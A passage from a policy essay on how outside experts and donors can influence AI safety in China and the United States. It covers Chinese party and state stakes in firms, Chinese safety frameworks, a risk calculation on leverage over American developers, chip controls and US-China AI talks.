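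The Chinese state can also influence companies through Communist Party committees inside large firms and through the 1% stakes with special rights that state bodies have bought in some subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. When Anthropic resisted a military request, a court ruled for the company and 149 former judges supported it. A Chinese company that resisted such a request could hardly expect similar support from courts or former judges.

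Foreign campaigners have very little access in China. Since 2017, foreign nonprofits have had to register with the police and find an official sponsor, and they may not fund political activities. In 2025 American newspapers reported that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. That would cut off the kind of informal contact between researchers and outsiders that Wagner described in San Francisco.

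Chinese experts can do more. Seventeen companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. The following July, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for judging when a model becomes too dangerous. A government-backed framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control among AI's risks. It's hard to tell how far these documents bind anyone, since the three Chinese companies that promised a safety framework in Seoul were late to publish one. But they suggest the Chinese government listens to experts it trusts, much as the US government listened to RAND. A foreign donor could support joint research or meetings with these experts, though too much foreign money might damage the government's trust in them.

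Foreigners can also put some pressure on Chinese developers. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, so researchers anywhere can test them and publish the dangers they find.

### Whether American leverage is worth less because of China

If nobody outside China can influence its developers, influence over American companies is worth less for some purposes and nearly as much for others. For example, if American companies have an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe and Chinese ones have an independent 2% chance, the total risk is 1 − 0.92 × 0.98, or 9.8%. Halving the American risk lowers the total by 3.9 percentage points, to 5.9%. Without any Chinese risk, it would lower the total by 4 points, so the risk from Chinese developers, whom campaigners can't influence, barely reduces the benefit of influencing American companies.

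If the two risks are swapped, halving the American one gains only 0.9 points. The value of leverage over American companies therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from them, which may be most of it while they lead. This applies to demands that make American models safer, but a long slowdown is different because Chinese developers could catch up.

American decisions can also affect Chinese developers indirectly. Better protection of model weights makes American work harder to steal, and chip controls slow rivals. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. If that is right, an expert who improves an American export rule has some influence over a Chinese company. But chip controls could also make Beijing less willing to cooperate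 on safety.

China is as much of an obstacle in nuclear policy as in AI governance, so a donor has little reason to prefer nuclear work because of China, unless AI safety turns out to need Chinese consent more than nuclear safety does.

The United States and China have at least begun official talks on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, and China said in its account of the talks that AI should always remain under human control. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released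 after the talks.

Vague promises like these leave room for outside experts, because someone has to define an AI incident and decide what each side must tell the other, and few officials in either country have done this before. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began unofficial talks on military AI in 2019, five years before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the talks contributed to that agreement, but they gave experts from both countries practice with the subject.
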